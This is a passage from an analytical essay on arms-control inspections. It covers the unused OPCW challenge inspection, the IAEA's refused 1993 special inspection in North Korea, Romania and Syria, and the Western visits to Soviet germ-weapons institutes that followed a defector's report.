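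A challenge inspection would add little to Ukraine's case against Russia. Russia is allowed to own tear gas for police use, so finding a depot full of it would not prove that troops had used it at the front. Ukraine lacks evidence of who gave the order to use it, which a Russian soldier or a captured document could supply. An insider's account would therefore be useful as evidence even without an inspection.

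Russia makes similar accusations against Ukraine and has also chosen a visit by invitation. In *Следствие везли*, an article in the Russian newspaper Izvestia, Фенин (2026) reported that Moscow expected OPCW experts to come in 2027. Britain has called on the Sudanese government to complete its own investigation into reports of chemical weapons use in Sudan's civil war.

### Which explanations hold up

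In most of these cases, no state requested a challenge inspection because an easier alternative was available. A technical assistance visit needs no council vote and no cooperation from the accused, and the state that invites the inspectors controls the territory. It also carries little risk of embarrassment, because the government usually already knows that somebody has been poisoned. In Salisbury, in Ukraine and in both Navalny cases, the evidence was with the victims, whereas the challenge inspection was designed with hidden factories and stockpiles in mind. The OPCW similarly says in its 2025 update that the treaty's drafters envisaged its two formal procedures in a different security and political environment. Easier alternatives do not explain the Iranian case, where there was no victim to sample, and they explain only the Douma part of the Syrian case.

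As an explanation, fear of exposing intelligence sources fits Iran best. Greengarden thinks it mattered less in Syria because victims had posted thousands of videos of the attacks, so a government could make its case from public material. But the videos showed gas and casualties in the streets, not what was inside the Barzah centre, so any request to inspect it would still have relied on secret evidence. When the Americans named the centre as a target, they showed they were willing to reveal their suspicion, though perhaps not the reasons for it. The treaty requires a state requesting an inspection to give its reasons, but no rule required the Pentagon to show the council anything before launching missiles. Giving those reasons is even more dangerous if they come from a person inside the site.

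A government may also fear that inspectors will find nothing. Laura Holgate, a former Obama administration official, said that an OPCW team finding nothing in Syria "just gives Assad-allied Russia ammunition to discredit the organization's efforts". Greengarden replies that following the treaty's procedures would add to the OPCW's credibility. What happened at Barzah supports Holgate's view. By April 2018 the OPCW had twice reported no violation there, and a third clean report would have made the American claim look worse. The same fear probably counted against inspecting Iran, and it would also apply to the Russian chemistry institute. Tips that name a building or room would reduce this fear, but only if they are recent.

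Governments may hold back for fear of retaliation, though none in these cases has given that as its reason. A state facing an inspection could respond by requesting an inspection of its accuser's military laboratories. Greengarden suggests that several governments sign the request together so that none stands out, and expects the council to block a retaliatory request as frivolous. That seems too confident, because blocking any request takes 31 votes. This rule stops the accused's friends from easily blocking an honest request, but it also makes a spiteful one hard to block. The accuser would then have to rely on managed access, which kept secrets safe in the British trial inspections but caused days of disruption.

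The accused state's allies have little power to stop a request. Greengarden counted twelve council members in 2018 that had condemned Syria and backed the air strikes, one more than the eleven needed to stop the council from blocking an inspection. Russia has since lost its council seat, in 2023, and has failed to win it back in three annual votes. In the most recent, on 24 November 2026, it got 46 votes against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia, according to TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote*. Allies are more useful after an inspection. The council can refer a grave violation to the United Nations, but Russia can veto any action by the Security Council. A government that expects a veto gains less from proving its case, which makes the drawbacks of asking harder to accept.

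### What the Secretariat could do if asked

Another possible reason is that the inspectors couldn't carry out a challenge inspection, although the OPCW says they could. In the year to July 2025, it gave 11 inspectors and other staff an introductory course on challenge inspections and investigations of alleged use, and held a practical workshop for 16. Another 13 inspectors practised complex scenarios with live chemical agents in Slovakia, and 18 took a negotiation course. Inspectors also trained in interviewing, which could help them check an insider's account with the insider's co-workers. The OPCW keeps equipment and a mobile laboratory ready to leave within the treaty's time limits, and its Situation Centre can support a team around the clock. A new Office of Special Missions organises all such deployments.

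Member governments have done less to prepare, and many have not made the standing arrangements for inspectors that the treaty requires. The table shows the position of the 193 members on 31 May 2025. The figure of 99 for flights is the total minus members with any arrangement, including those that only told the OPCW how to speed up a clearance.

| Arrangement | Members that had made it | Members that had not |
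|---|---|---|
| Two-year visas issued or promised, or no visa needed | 144 | 49 |
| Designated points of entry | 142 | 51 |
| Some arrangement for clearing non-scheduled flights | 94 | 99 |
| Radio frequencies for inspectors, or a way to get them | 86 | 107 |

Gaps in the arrangements for visas and flight clearance matter most at short notice, because a team without either cannot arrive on time. A government with something to hide has the least reason to fix these gaps. The OPCW has also asked for more agreements on independent air transport, which it would need where commercial airlines don't fly.

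Staffing is another weakness. Inspectors may serve for at most seven years, so the inspectorate loses experience, though the Director-General has been able to rehire former inspectors since November 2024. Money may become a third weakness. Koblentz (2026) warns in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the United States has halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

No real request has tested the OPCW's claim that it has "maintained its readiness". Its work in Syria and Ukraine suggests that it could field a competent team. It is much less certain that it could field thirty people on time in an uncooperative country, at a site as large as the one in Tucker's scenario. Still, nothing in these cases suggests that doubts about the inspectors' ability kept any government from requesting an inspection.

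### Deterrence or disuse

Challenge inspections may deter cheating even though no state has ever requested one. A government thinking of building a secret nerve agent plant has to consider that inspectors could be inside it within days. If this threat works perfectly, nobody builds the plant and nobody has cause to request an inspection. The absence of requests could therefore result from either complete deterrence or complete neglect of the procedure.

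Coe and Vaynman's τ, the chance of spotting secret cheating in a given period, helps to show what the argument requires. Suppose that a violation would escape every other form of monitoring. Let s be the chance that some government comes to suspect the site without being able to prove anything, p the chance that it then requests an inspection, and q the chance that the inspectors find enough to expose the cheat. The challenge inspection then adds

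s × p × q

to τ. With invented numbers, let s be 0.5 and q be 0.4. If governments nearly always act on their suspicions, so that p is 0.9, the inspection adds 0.18. If p is 0.05, it adds 0.01. Insider tips raise s, and precise ones raise q as well, but neither helps much while p stays close to zero.

Deterrence depends on the p that a potential cheat expects, and each accusation that ends without a request gives it reason to expect a lower one. Greengarden similarly writes that members must show they are willing to use the mechanism if it is to deter. Defenders of the deterrence view can answer that the cheat cannot rule out a future request from a reckless government, and that even a small chance of exposure may outweigh the benefit of a weapon with limited military value.

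Syria is the best-documented test of whether the threat of inspection deters violations, and it counts against deterrence. Assad joined the convention in 2013 and, as Koblentz notes, went on using chemical weapons after the OPCW had verified the destruction of his declared stockpile. Most of the attacks involved chlorine, which he could keep legally. The treaty may have pushed him towards it, but the loss of his declared stockpile explains the shift just as well, and he also used sarin in 2017. This one failure doesn't rule out that the threat of inspection has deterred others.

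If deterrence explains the lack of requests, governments should rarely announce that they know of a violation at a particular site and then decline to ask for an inspection. Barzah is one such case, and the American accusation against Iran may be another if Washington had a location in mind. More such cases would point to disuse instead.

Syria's files and former officials could provide more direct evidence of whether the threat of a challenge inspection deters cheating, now that the new government is cooperating. If Assad's planners abandoned a plant, or kept weapons on the move, because they feared a challenge inspection, that would be the first real proof of deterrence. If their papers discuss satellites, air strikes and routine visits but never mention challenge inspections, that would be good evidence that the planners didn't take the threat into account. Drills and cleaning plans would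 prove little by themselves, because innocent governments prepare too. The US Defense Department, for example, runs a programme to prepare American sites for inspectors.

If other members corrected their declarations or closed suspect facilities after the first request for a challenge inspection, it would suggest that they had never expected one.

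## North Korea, 1993: the special inspection that was refused

The IAEA can ask for extra access without one government first accusing another. In February 1993 its Director General, Hans Blix, asked North Korea to admit inspectors to two undeclared sites at its Nyongbyon nuclear centre. North Korea refused, gave notice that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and never let the inspectors into the two sites. As far as the public record shows, this is still the only special inspection that the IAEA has requested from an unwilling state.

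### What the Agency has to show

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Each state signs a safeguards agreement with the Agency that follows a standard model. North Korea's took effect on 10 April 1992, and its Articles 18, 73 and 77 correspond to the model's paragraphs of the same numbers. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) contains the text of these articles and the letters that the two sides exchanged.

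Under Article 73, the Agency may make a special inspection to check a special report, in which a state tells the Agency about something unusual. It may also make one if it considers that the information it has from the state, including the state's explanations and the results of routine inspections, "is not adequate for the Agency to fulfil its responsibilities". An inspection is special if it exceeds the agreed amount of routine inspection or covers information or places that inspectors can't normally see.

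On paper, a special inspection requires little evidence. A government that requests a chemical weapons inspection must say which rule the other state may have broken, but the IAEA only has to judge that its own knowledge has gaps. An insider tip could expose such a gap. However, the article concerns whether what the state has supplied is adequate, so the state would get a chance to explain before a tip led to an inspection.

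Article 77 requires the Agency and the state to consult "forthwith", and the Agency obtains access to extra places only "in agreement with" the state. If they disagree, the state can ask the Agency's Board of Governors, a council of 35 governments, to consider the question, and either side can take the dispute to three arbitrators, which could take months. Article 18 stops a state from using arbitration to stall, because the Board can call on the state to act without delay even if arbitration is under way. To do so, the Board must decide, on a report from the Director General, that the action is "essential and urgent" for verifying that nuclear material has not gone into weapons.

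The Board can ask for a special inspection, but the Director General makes the decision, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Seeks IAEA Leverage in Syria Probe*. The Board does not have to approve the inspection and cannot block it. Its main role comes after a state refuses, when its decision puts the state under a clear duty to comply. The Board cannot force entry, but if the state still refuses, the Board can find under Article 19 that the Agency is unable to verify that no material has gone into weapons, and report the state to the United Nations Security Council.

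Safeguards agreements set no notice period for special inspections, as a British minister told Parliament in December 1992 (Hansard, 1992). The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a time limit for almost every step of an inspection, whereas a special inspection takes as long as the consultations do.

### Two gloves that did not match

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, but until 1992 its safeguards agreement with the Agency, from 1977, covered only two research facilities. On 4 May 1992, under a new agreement, it sent the Agency its initial report, a list of its nuclear material and installations. The list included a nearly finished plant called the Radiochemical Laboratory. North Korea said it had used the plant once, in 1990, to reprocess damaged fuel rods from a small reactor, and had obtained a little plutonium. Reprocessing dissolves used reactor fuel to extract the plutonium,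 which can go into a bomb, and leaves radioactive waste.

When Blix visited in May 1992, his hosts told him that their only earlier experience was a 1975–77 experiment that had separated a few grams. They had apparently gone from that to building a huge plant, without a pilot plant in between.

Inspectors then took samples. The mix of plutonium isotopes in reactor fuel changes the longer the fuel stays in the reactor, so plutonium and waste from the same batch should show the same mix. By July the results had begun to contradict North Korea's declaration. In a briefing to the Security Council the following April, published by the IAEA (1993), Blix compared the plutonium and waste samples to "two gloves which don't match" and said that there should be two more gloves somewhere. The mismatch suggested that North Korea had plutonium it had not declared and waste it had not shown. The analyses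 also suggested that it had reprocessed fuel several times instead of once.

North Korea probably did not realise how much the samples would reveal. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews from the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a former IAEA official recalls that the Agency's work in Iraq had just given it much better methods of analysis, and that the North Koreans let inspectors take smears without knowing what those methods could do.

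The mismatch did not prove that North Korea was building a bomb. Blix told the Security Council that states often make mistakes in their reports and usually clear them up, and North Korea did clear up some minor ones. The Agency also could not determine from the samples whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams, roughly the scale of a laboratory experiment, or the kilograms needed for a weapon.

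The Agency therefore looked for the waste. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but according to Blix, producing each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. Five kilograms would leave about 1,000 cubic metres, which is hard to hide.

### Pictures from another government

The Agency had received information from what Blix called "a third party" about places at Nyongbyon that seemed to be connected with nuclear waste. In September 1992, North Korea let Agency officials briefly visit two sites. The officials became convinced that one had nothing to do with nuclear work and dropped it. The other was a building near the Radiochemical Laboratory, under military control. Their hosts told them it had one storey, and they saw some military equipment inside.

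The Agency later saw satellite pictures, taken during the building's construction, of a lower storey that landscaping had since hidden. Its layout strongly suggested a store for nuclear waste. Other pictures from that autumn showed a second place with the layout of a waste site, which was being covered with earth and planted with trees and shrubs. The road to it had been erased. Blix said that the site closely resembled a waste site at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, which the Agency's inspectors knew from their work in Iraq.

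Blix did not tell the Security Council which government had supplied the pictures. North Korea said it was the United States, which is almost certainly right.

The Agency's account mentions no insider tip. The Agency's own measurements triggered its request for a special inspection, and foreign satellite images showed it where to look. An informant may still have played a part earlier. The former official interviewed by PNNL remembers that intelligence identified some of the facilities and satellites identified others, so a human source could have told the Americans where to point their satellites. The Agency's case did not depend on knowing whether one had.

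### From an invitation to a formal request

Blix first tried to get in without a special inspection, which the Agency had never imposed on an undeclared site. The Agency thought North Korea would accept an informal visit more easily. North Korea's minister of atomic energy, Choi Hak Gun, had earlier invited Agency officials to see any site they liked, whether or not it was in the initial report. At a meeting in Vienna on 30 November and 1 December 1992, Blix asked to use that invitation to visit the building again and take samples. Choi's side replied that taking samples on such a visit would not be "normal", but did not refuse.

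The cables that followed brought no agreement. On 9 January 1993, Blix signalled that he might invoke Articles 73 and 77. Senior officials went to Pyongyang from 20 to 22 January and explained that the Agency could not confirm the initial report without the samples. A regular inspection team then held discussions for nearly two weeks but again did not get into either site.

On 9 February Blix formally requested the special inspection, attaching a list of the main inconsistencies and naming the two sites. Choi replied on 15 February that he would come to Vienna with experts, but two days of talks with him produced nothing on the main points.

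The Board met from 22 to 25 February. It went into closed session because the Agency's experts were presenting confidential safeguards data. They also showed the governors satellite pictures of the apparent waste site before and after it was covered and planted with trees. According to the former official in the PNNL interviews, governors were used to discussion and statements, and had never before been shown a presentation of the evidence on one state.

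The Board then adopted a resolution without a vote. It decided that access to the two sites and to the additional information was "essential and urgent", the words of Article 18, and gave Blix a month to report back. The next day, Blix proposed sending an inspection team to arrive in Pyongyang on 16 March, 106 days after the Agency first asked to take samples from the building. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's timetable, an accused state can keep inspectors out for about five days at most.

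The inspection team never left for North Korea. On 10 March, Choi wrote that the country was in a "state of semi-war" because the United States and South Korea had resumed Team Spirit, a large joint exercise, and so it could not consider receiving inspectors. Blix answered that this did not suspend the safeguards agreement. On 12 March, North Korea announced that it was withdrawing from the NPT. Withdrawal takes three months, and Blix pointed out that the safeguards agreement remained in force until then.

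North Korea still refused after two more rounds of letters and another Board resolution. On 1 April, 51 days after the formal request, the Board found North Korea in non-compliance with the agreement and reported it to the Security Council. It also found that the Agency could not verify that North Korea had not diverted nuclear material to weapons. The Board did not have to decide whether North Korea had hidden plutonium, because denying access was itself a breach.

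### What "prima facie evidence" meant

In his briefing to the Security Council a few days later, Blix said that North Korea could not prevent an inspection simply by declaring the sites military or non-nuclear, because there was "prima facie evidence of nuclear and safeguards relevance of the sites". Prima facie evidence is enough, at first sight, to support a claim until the other side answers it, but it is much weaker than proof. Blix was claiming only that the two sites probably held something the Agency needed to check.

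The phrase does not come from the articles on special inspections. Article 73 has a test for whether the Agency may look further, but none for where it may look. The mismatched samples easily met that test, but they could not justify digging in one spot at Nyongbyon rather than another, so Blix needed evidence about the particular sites. He had the layout of the buried storey, the resemblance to Tuwaitha, the earth and the new trees, and the fact that both sites lay inside a nuclear centre. North Korea could have answered this evidence by allowing samples, but not with a bare denial.

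An insider could have filled the same gap. A technician could have told the Agency about the waste tank under the floor, and might also have known whether the plutonium came to grams or kilograms. But the governors could judge a photograph for themselves. Blix could hardly have brought a North Korean technician before 35 governments, so he would have had to ask them to trust his account of what an unnamed person had said.

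### North Korea's objections

North Korea said the sites were military and therefore did not concern the Agency. Blix replied that military sites were not exempt if the Agency had reason to think they were relevant to safeguards, and that he had no interest in their non-nuclear contents. In December he had told Choi that his only aim at the building was to find out what the spaces under the floor were for. In March he offered to discuss arrangements to protect military secrets, as long as they did not weaken the inspection or the sampling. This offer amounted to managed access, but North Korea did not take it up.

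North Korea also objected to the source of the information. In an April 1994 memorandum, which the IAEA circulated as *Communication dated 20 April 1994 received from the Permanent Mission* (1994), its foreign ministry argued that nothing in the Agency's statute or the safeguards agreement allowed inspectors to use a third country's intelligence, and called the satellite pictures forgeries. The Agency answered that its own samples had cast doubt on the initial report, so it could not ignore what it knew about the two sites.

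The Agency's argument was stronger. The articles on special inspections neither mention nor forbid the use of foreign intelligence, and the mismatch would have met Article 73's test even without the pictures. The objection would have been much harder to answer if the Agency had had only the pictures. North Korea could have tested the forgery charge quickly by letting the inspectors look under the floor. Still, the Agency was right to treat such leads with caution, since one of the two sites its officials visited in September had turned out to be innocent.

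North Korea's security objection was more serious. It described itself as at war with the United States, and argued that accepting this inspection would legitimise American spying and lead to demands for "one military site today and another tomorrow". Coe and Vaynman's argument that arms control inspections reveal military weaknesses as well as violations applies well to a small, isolated state in that position. The United States had supplied the pictures and might also bomb the sites. Blix's offer reduced this risk for the two sites but could not rule out further requests.

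North Korea also complained of double standards. According to the memorandum, the Agency had carried out more than 100 rounds of inspections in other countries without making an issue of their weapons programmes, but had demanded a special inspection in North Korea after only six. The Agency had indeed been reluctant to demand special inspections. The former official told PNNL that nobody was using them at the time, because asking for one meant saying that the state was under suspicion. However, what inspections find matters more than how many there are, and North Korea did not point to another country where samples had contradicted the declaration in this way.

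### From refusal to the Agreed Framework

On 11 May 1993 the Security Council adopted Resolution 825, which called on North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty. In a joint statement with the United States on 11 June, North Korea suspended its withdrawal, a day before it would have taken effect. It then claimed a "unique status" in which it owed the Agency only enough access to keep cameras and seals working at the declared facilities. The Agency did not accept this claim.

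When an Agency team went to Pyongyang in September, the North Koreans would not discuss the two sites. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1993), they demanded that the Agency apologise for the special inspection controversy, cancel its resolutions and call the responsible staff to account. By December, Blix was telling the Board that safeguards no longer gave any meaningful assurance even about the declared facilities.

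In March 1994 inspectors returned to those facilities with an agreed list of activities. At the Radiochemical Laboratory, North Korea refused to let them take smears around the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle plutonium. It said in a memorandum that the Agency would use such samples to "frame up" more inconsistencies. By then it clearly understood what a smear could show, whatever it had known about sampling in 1992.

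The reactor's fuel offered another way to find out how much plutonium North Korea had made. North Korea said that the fuel was the reactor's first load. If so, it could not have secretly removed an earlier load and reprocessed it. The Agency could have checked this by selecting and securing certain rods as they came out and measuring them later. The IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1994) reports that North Korea began unloading the reactor in May 1994 without the safeguards that the Agency had asked for. North Korea turned down three ways of preserving the evidence, and by early June it could no longer be preserved.

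The Board suspended all but medical aid on 10 June, and North Korea left the IAEA three days later. Former US president Jimmy Carter then met North Korea's president, which eased the crisis. On 21 October, the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet On DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2003), the United States agreed to arrange for modern power reactors totaling about 2,000 megawatts. In return, North Korea would freeze and eventually dismantle its existing reactors and reprocessing plant, and IAEA inspectors would live at Nyongbyon to monitor the freeze.

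The deal put off the question of the waste, because North Korea had to comply fully with safeguards only before the key nuclear parts of the new reactors were delivered. By 2002 the builders expected to deliver the first of those parts in mid-2005, but the deal collapsed before then. In October 2002 the United States said that North Korea had admitted to a uranium enrichment programme, and on 27 December North Korea ordered the inspectors out. The Agency never verified North Korea's initial report of 1992.

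### Did the request fail?

Because North Korea refused the inspection, nobody sampled either site, and the Agency never learned whether the country had hidden grams or kilograms of plutonium. The request may also have made things worse, because inspectors lost much of their access to the declared facilities in the dispute that followed. Between February 1993 and March 1994, the cameras at the Radiochemical Laboratory stopped at times, and inspectors later found broken seals, though their samples showed no sign of recent reprocessing.

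The request arguably succeeded, because other governments also learned something from the refusal. Before February 1993 the Agency had a technical question about isotopes that few diplomats could follow, but seven weeks later it had a formal breach that anyone could understand and that the Security Council had to take up. The Board's first two resolutions passed without a vote, so no governor was willing to oppose the request openly at that stage.

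A refusal is only moderate evidence of guilt, however. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state hiding plutonium would refuse 90 per cent of the time, and that an innocent state that feared an American attack would refuse 30 per cent of the time. Someone who thought guilt and innocence equally likely before the refusal should afterwards put the chance of guilt at

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75

That is a real change but far from proof, and a single sample could have moved it much further. North Korea's refusal was so damaging because the earlier mismatch had already made an innocent explanation unlikely. If the Agency had been acting on one defector's word, more governments would have accepted that a state in a "semi-war" might refuse for military reasons.

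The Agreed Framework is harder to credit to the request. The request led to the withdrawal notice, which brought the United States into negotiations, but the agreement came out of the crisis over the reactor fuel a year later. North Korea also did fairly well out of refusing. It received a promise of new reactors and kept the two sites closed to inspectors, and the Security Council did no more than call on it to comply. The experts at Tucker's workshop expected a violator to find refusal less damaging than exposure, and North Korea's experience supports that view.

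The request was probably still right. Otherwise, Blix would have gone on inspecting the declared facilities while knowing that the declaration was false or incomplete, and other states would have learned that the Agency would not press a discrepancy. But a request for a special inspection can only expose a refusal. Penalizing the refusal is up to governments, which did little in 1993.

### Romania: an inspection by invitation

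The IAEA had already carried out a special inspection in 1992, in Romania, at the government's request. On 29 April that year, the Romanian authorities sent the Agency a special report after discovering that the former communist regime had done small-scale reprocessing research without declaring it. According to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1992), inspectors confirmed that experiments in December 1985 had separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium.

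The Board treated this as non-compliance, but was satisfied that Romania had corrected it and thanked the new government for coming forward. It reported the matter to the Security Council for information only.

The Romanian government had inside knowledge of the experiments but did not face the risk that an insider takes. It was exposing its predecessors' violation and had nothing to lose by inviting inspectors in. The case shows that special inspections work when the state wants them to. When Blix turned to North Korea, the Agency had therefore carried out a special inspection but had never demanded one.

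### Syria: the power left unused

In September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria that the United States said was a nearly finished reactor of North Korean design. Syria let IAEA inspectors visit once, in June 2008, and then kept them out.

Outside experts soon called for a special inspection. *The IAEA Should Call for a Special Inspection in Syria* (Acton, Fitzpatrick and Goldschmidt, 2009) urged the Agency to stop relying on voluntary cooperation and make its requests legally binding, and urged the Board to find Syria in non-compliance if it refused. In November 2010, Olli Heinonen, the Agency's head of safeguards until that summer, also called for one in *The Case for an Immediate IAEA Special Inspection in Syria* (Heinonen, 2010), arguing that the Agency's reluctance to use the power was damaging its credibility. The Washington Times (2011) reported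 that 25 members of the US Congress had also urged a special inspection in March 2011, and that Syria had blocked access to three other sites that might be linked to the reactor.

Yukiya Amano, the second IAEA director general after Blix, called a special inspection in Syria "one of the options", according to The National's *IAEA considers forced inspection of Syrian nuclear site*, but he never requested one. He may have expected a repeat of 1993, with another refusal and another state threatening to leave the treaty. In 2011 the Board found Syria in non-compliance, as it had found North Korea. This time it did so without first demanding a special inspection. This weakens the argument that a request is worth making for the sake of the refusal, because a formal request adds little when a state is already openly keeping inspectors out.

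After the fall of Bashar al-Assad, Syria's new government sent the Agency a letter on 17 July 2026 disclosing nuclear material at an undeclared site (Yeni Şafak, *Syria places 73 tons of uranium under IAEA safeguards*). In August, inspectors entered Dair Alzour for the first time since 2008 (Fayez and Dincel, 2026, *Syria grants IAEA access to Deir ez-Zor site for 1st time*). The Agency concluded that Assad's government had failed to declare a reactor under construction, a fuel fabrication plant and a fuel storage site (ABC News, 2026, *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour*). On 9 September the Board unanimously closed the investigation (Liechtenstein, 2026, *UN nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe into Syria’s past secret nuclear*).

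The evidence at Dair Alzour survived for eighteen years. Syrian and IAEA experts were still removing parts of the reactor from under reinforced concrete in September 2026, so inspectors with full access in 2009 or 2010 would very probably have found them.

In August the inspectors also went to a second location, which the new Syrian authorities had pointed out, according to Al-Monitor's *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (2026). The Agency has not said publicly where it is, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was one of the three sites that Syria had closed to inspectors. If it was not, a special inspection of Dair Alzour would not have led inspectors there, and they would have needed someone who had worked in the programme to tell them it existed.

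## The Soviet germ weapons programme: a defector's report and the visits that followed

Vladimir Pasechnik, a research institute director in Leningrad who had worked in the secret programme, defected to Britain in October 1989 and reported that the Soviet Union was developing germ weapons on a vast scale. In January 1991 American and British officials visited his old institute, although no treaty gave them the right to enter it.

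### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since March 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Britain's first draft provided for on-site verification, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed that provision when they negotiated the final text, according to US congressional testimony by a historian of the Soviet programme (Leitenberg, 2014, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*).

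The convention has no inspectorate, and its members have no right to demand an inspection. A government that suspects another of a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where Moscow has a veto. Members also exchange reports on their laboratories, but no inspector checks them. *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2023), a study by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, calls verification the "elusive" layer of the regime.

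From 1995 to 2001, governments negotiated a protocol to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and its ambassador argued that the traditional approach was "not a workable structure for biological weapons". *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen, 2002) reports that the United States also tried to end the negotiating group's mandate that December, less than two hours before a review conference was due to close. Dando and Whitby (2025) wrote in January 2025 that the treaty still lacked the declarations, visits and inspections that the Chemical Weapons Convention has.

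Germ weapons are also hard to find from outside. The buildings have few features a satellite could recognise, and the same fermenters can make vaccines or anthrax.

### What Pasechnik told the British

While visiting France, Pasechnik walked into the British embassy in Paris and asked for asylum. British officials flew him to England within hours and questioned him at length. His Institute of Ultrapure Preparations belonged to Biopreparat, which the Soviet government had set up in 1973 to do weapons work under a civilian name. According to his Irish Times obituary, *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons*, he described a network of laboratories whose several thousand staff worked on diseases such as anthrax, plague, smallpox and Marburg virus.

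Christopher Davis, an officer on Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff, took part in the debriefing and later described it in an interview, Frontline's *Dr. Christopher Davis*. He was most alarmed that much of the programme was strategic, meaning the weapons could decide a war by striking the enemy's home population. Pasechnik also reported work on what became known as "super plague", strains the scientists were trying to make more virulent and resistant to antibiotics.

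British analysts already had grounds to believe him. In 1979 anthrax spores had escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed people living downwind. By the mid-1980s Britain and the United States had collected a good deal of other intelligence, though many academics doubted it. Davis said the analysts had "quite a lot of the bones" of the programme but little detail about the weapons.

David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in every visit that followed, wrote the fullest account of what happened next. *The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly, 2002) reports that Pasechnik's defection got the attention of President George Bush and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher, which earlier intelligence had not done. Other intelligence helped officials judge whether Pasechnik was credible.

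Satellite images and an anthrax outbreak could support his claim that a programme existed, but he was probably the only source for much of what he said about individual laboratories. He also knew only part of the programme, because Biopreparat staff, even managers, lacked the clearance to learn about high-level military decisions, and the armed forces ran their own closed institutes.

### A private protest

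Bush met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, at Malta five weeks after the defection and did not mention it. On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors in Moscow delivered a joint private protest to the Foreign Ministry, according to *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010), a selection of translated Kremlin documents. Leitenberg dates the protest to March, but a memo that a Politburo member sent Gorbachev on 15 May supports the later date.

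Washington and London did not want to accuse Moscow publicly. They were negotiating with Gorbachev over the future of Germany, and his power at home was fading, so they did not want to weaken him further. They also hoped that Moscow would confess more readily if it did not lose face. Davis summed up the message as "we are not going to attack you publicly".

The silence also kept Pasechnik out of the newspapers. The Spectator (1993) claimed in January of that year to be the first British publication to name him. But the Soviet government knew that an institute director had vanished, and within weeks it began preparing for awkward questions. Pasechnik was safe because he was already in England, whereas an informant still working in Leningrad would have needed much better protection.

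In Moscow, the officials with the most to hide handled the accusation. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry had proposed exchanging some information with the Americans about Sverdlovsk, but the defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, had the idea dropped. After the protest, Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of military industry, wrote Gorbachev a misleading account of the programme. In July officials met in Zaikov's office to draft Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze's reply to his American counterpart, James Baker. It included the sentence "We have no biological weapons."

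Historians disagree slightly about how much Gorbachev knew. Hoffman finds Gorbachev's role before May 1990 unclear, but Leitenberg is certain that he knew of the illegal programme and repeatedly denied it. By Leitenberg's count, Western leaders, ministers or senior officials pressed the Soviet leadership to close the programme as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, without success.

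Gorbachev agreed in 1990 to let a joint team visit Biopreparat facilities. The two sides then negotiated over which sites to visit, for how long, with how many people, and over vaccinations. Kelly believed these talks gave the Soviet authorities time to clean up and invent cover stories.

### January 1991: four institutes

The team had no more than 15 members, including interpreters, and spent about two weeks at four institutes. The two governments had chosen these institutes because Pasechnik knew them well and could say what was inside. The hosts allowed no video and insisted on taking any photographs themselves. The visitors made no progress with documents, and the two sides argued over samples.

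At Obolensk, south of Moscow, the inspectors wanted to see the plague laboratories and the chambers for testing aerosols, the fine airborne particles that spread a germ weapon. Their hosts kept them out of some of these rooms, claiming that quarantine rules applied. When Davis got into a six-sided steel chamber, the lights did not work. A colleague handed him a small torch, and a Soviet official grabbed it and would not let go for several minutes, apparently thinking it was a secret sampling device. The chamber's inner door was badly dented. Davis took the dents as evidence of explosive tests, but his hosts said workmen had hammered the door to make it fit.

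At Koltsovo, in Siberia, technical staff admitted that they were researching smallpox. Senior officials then contradicted them, and kept Davis's group waiting for an hour or more while they made telephone calls. The World Health Organization had approved only two places to hold the virus, in Moscow and Atlanta. At Pasechnik's own institute in Leningrad, the hosts said that the test chambers were for agricultural projects and that the enclosed milling machines ground salt.

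The visitors left more suspicious than they had arrived. They had found no weapons and, in Kelly's words, no "smoking gun", but they had seen equipment that matched Pasechnik's descriptions and heard explanations that made little sense. The equipment, which included an explosive test chamber, is the stronger evidence because it does not depend on how anyone interpreted a conversation. Inspectors who know what a defector has said may read guilt into any evasive answer, and Kelly himself noted that other intelligence coloured the technical assessments.

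Without the tip, the team would probably have seen four well-equipped civilian institutes and had little reason to ask about a particular chamber. Unlike the worker in the Chamberlain scenario, Pasechnik could direct inspectors to individual rooms. However, his information was more than a year old when they arrived, and his former colleagues knew what he could have told them.

### A second insider

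Gorbachev had asked for nothing in return when he issued his invitation, but by late 1990 Soviet officials were expecting to visit Western sites as well. In December 1991 a Soviet team toured four places in the United States, three of them military sites that had contributed to the American germ weapons programme before President Nixon ended it in 1969. They saw decaying bunkers and abandoned filling lines. Moscow officially claimed that the Americans had mothballed their programme and could restart it.

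One of the visitors, Kanatjan Alibekov, now known as Ken Alibek, disagreed. He was the first deputy director of Biopreparat and had believed that the Americans had a programme until he saw the ruins. In another interview, Frontline's *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov*, he says that a general threatened to dismiss the military members of the team if they found no evidence of an American programme. Alibek refused to report one, resigned within weeks and fled to the United States in 1992.

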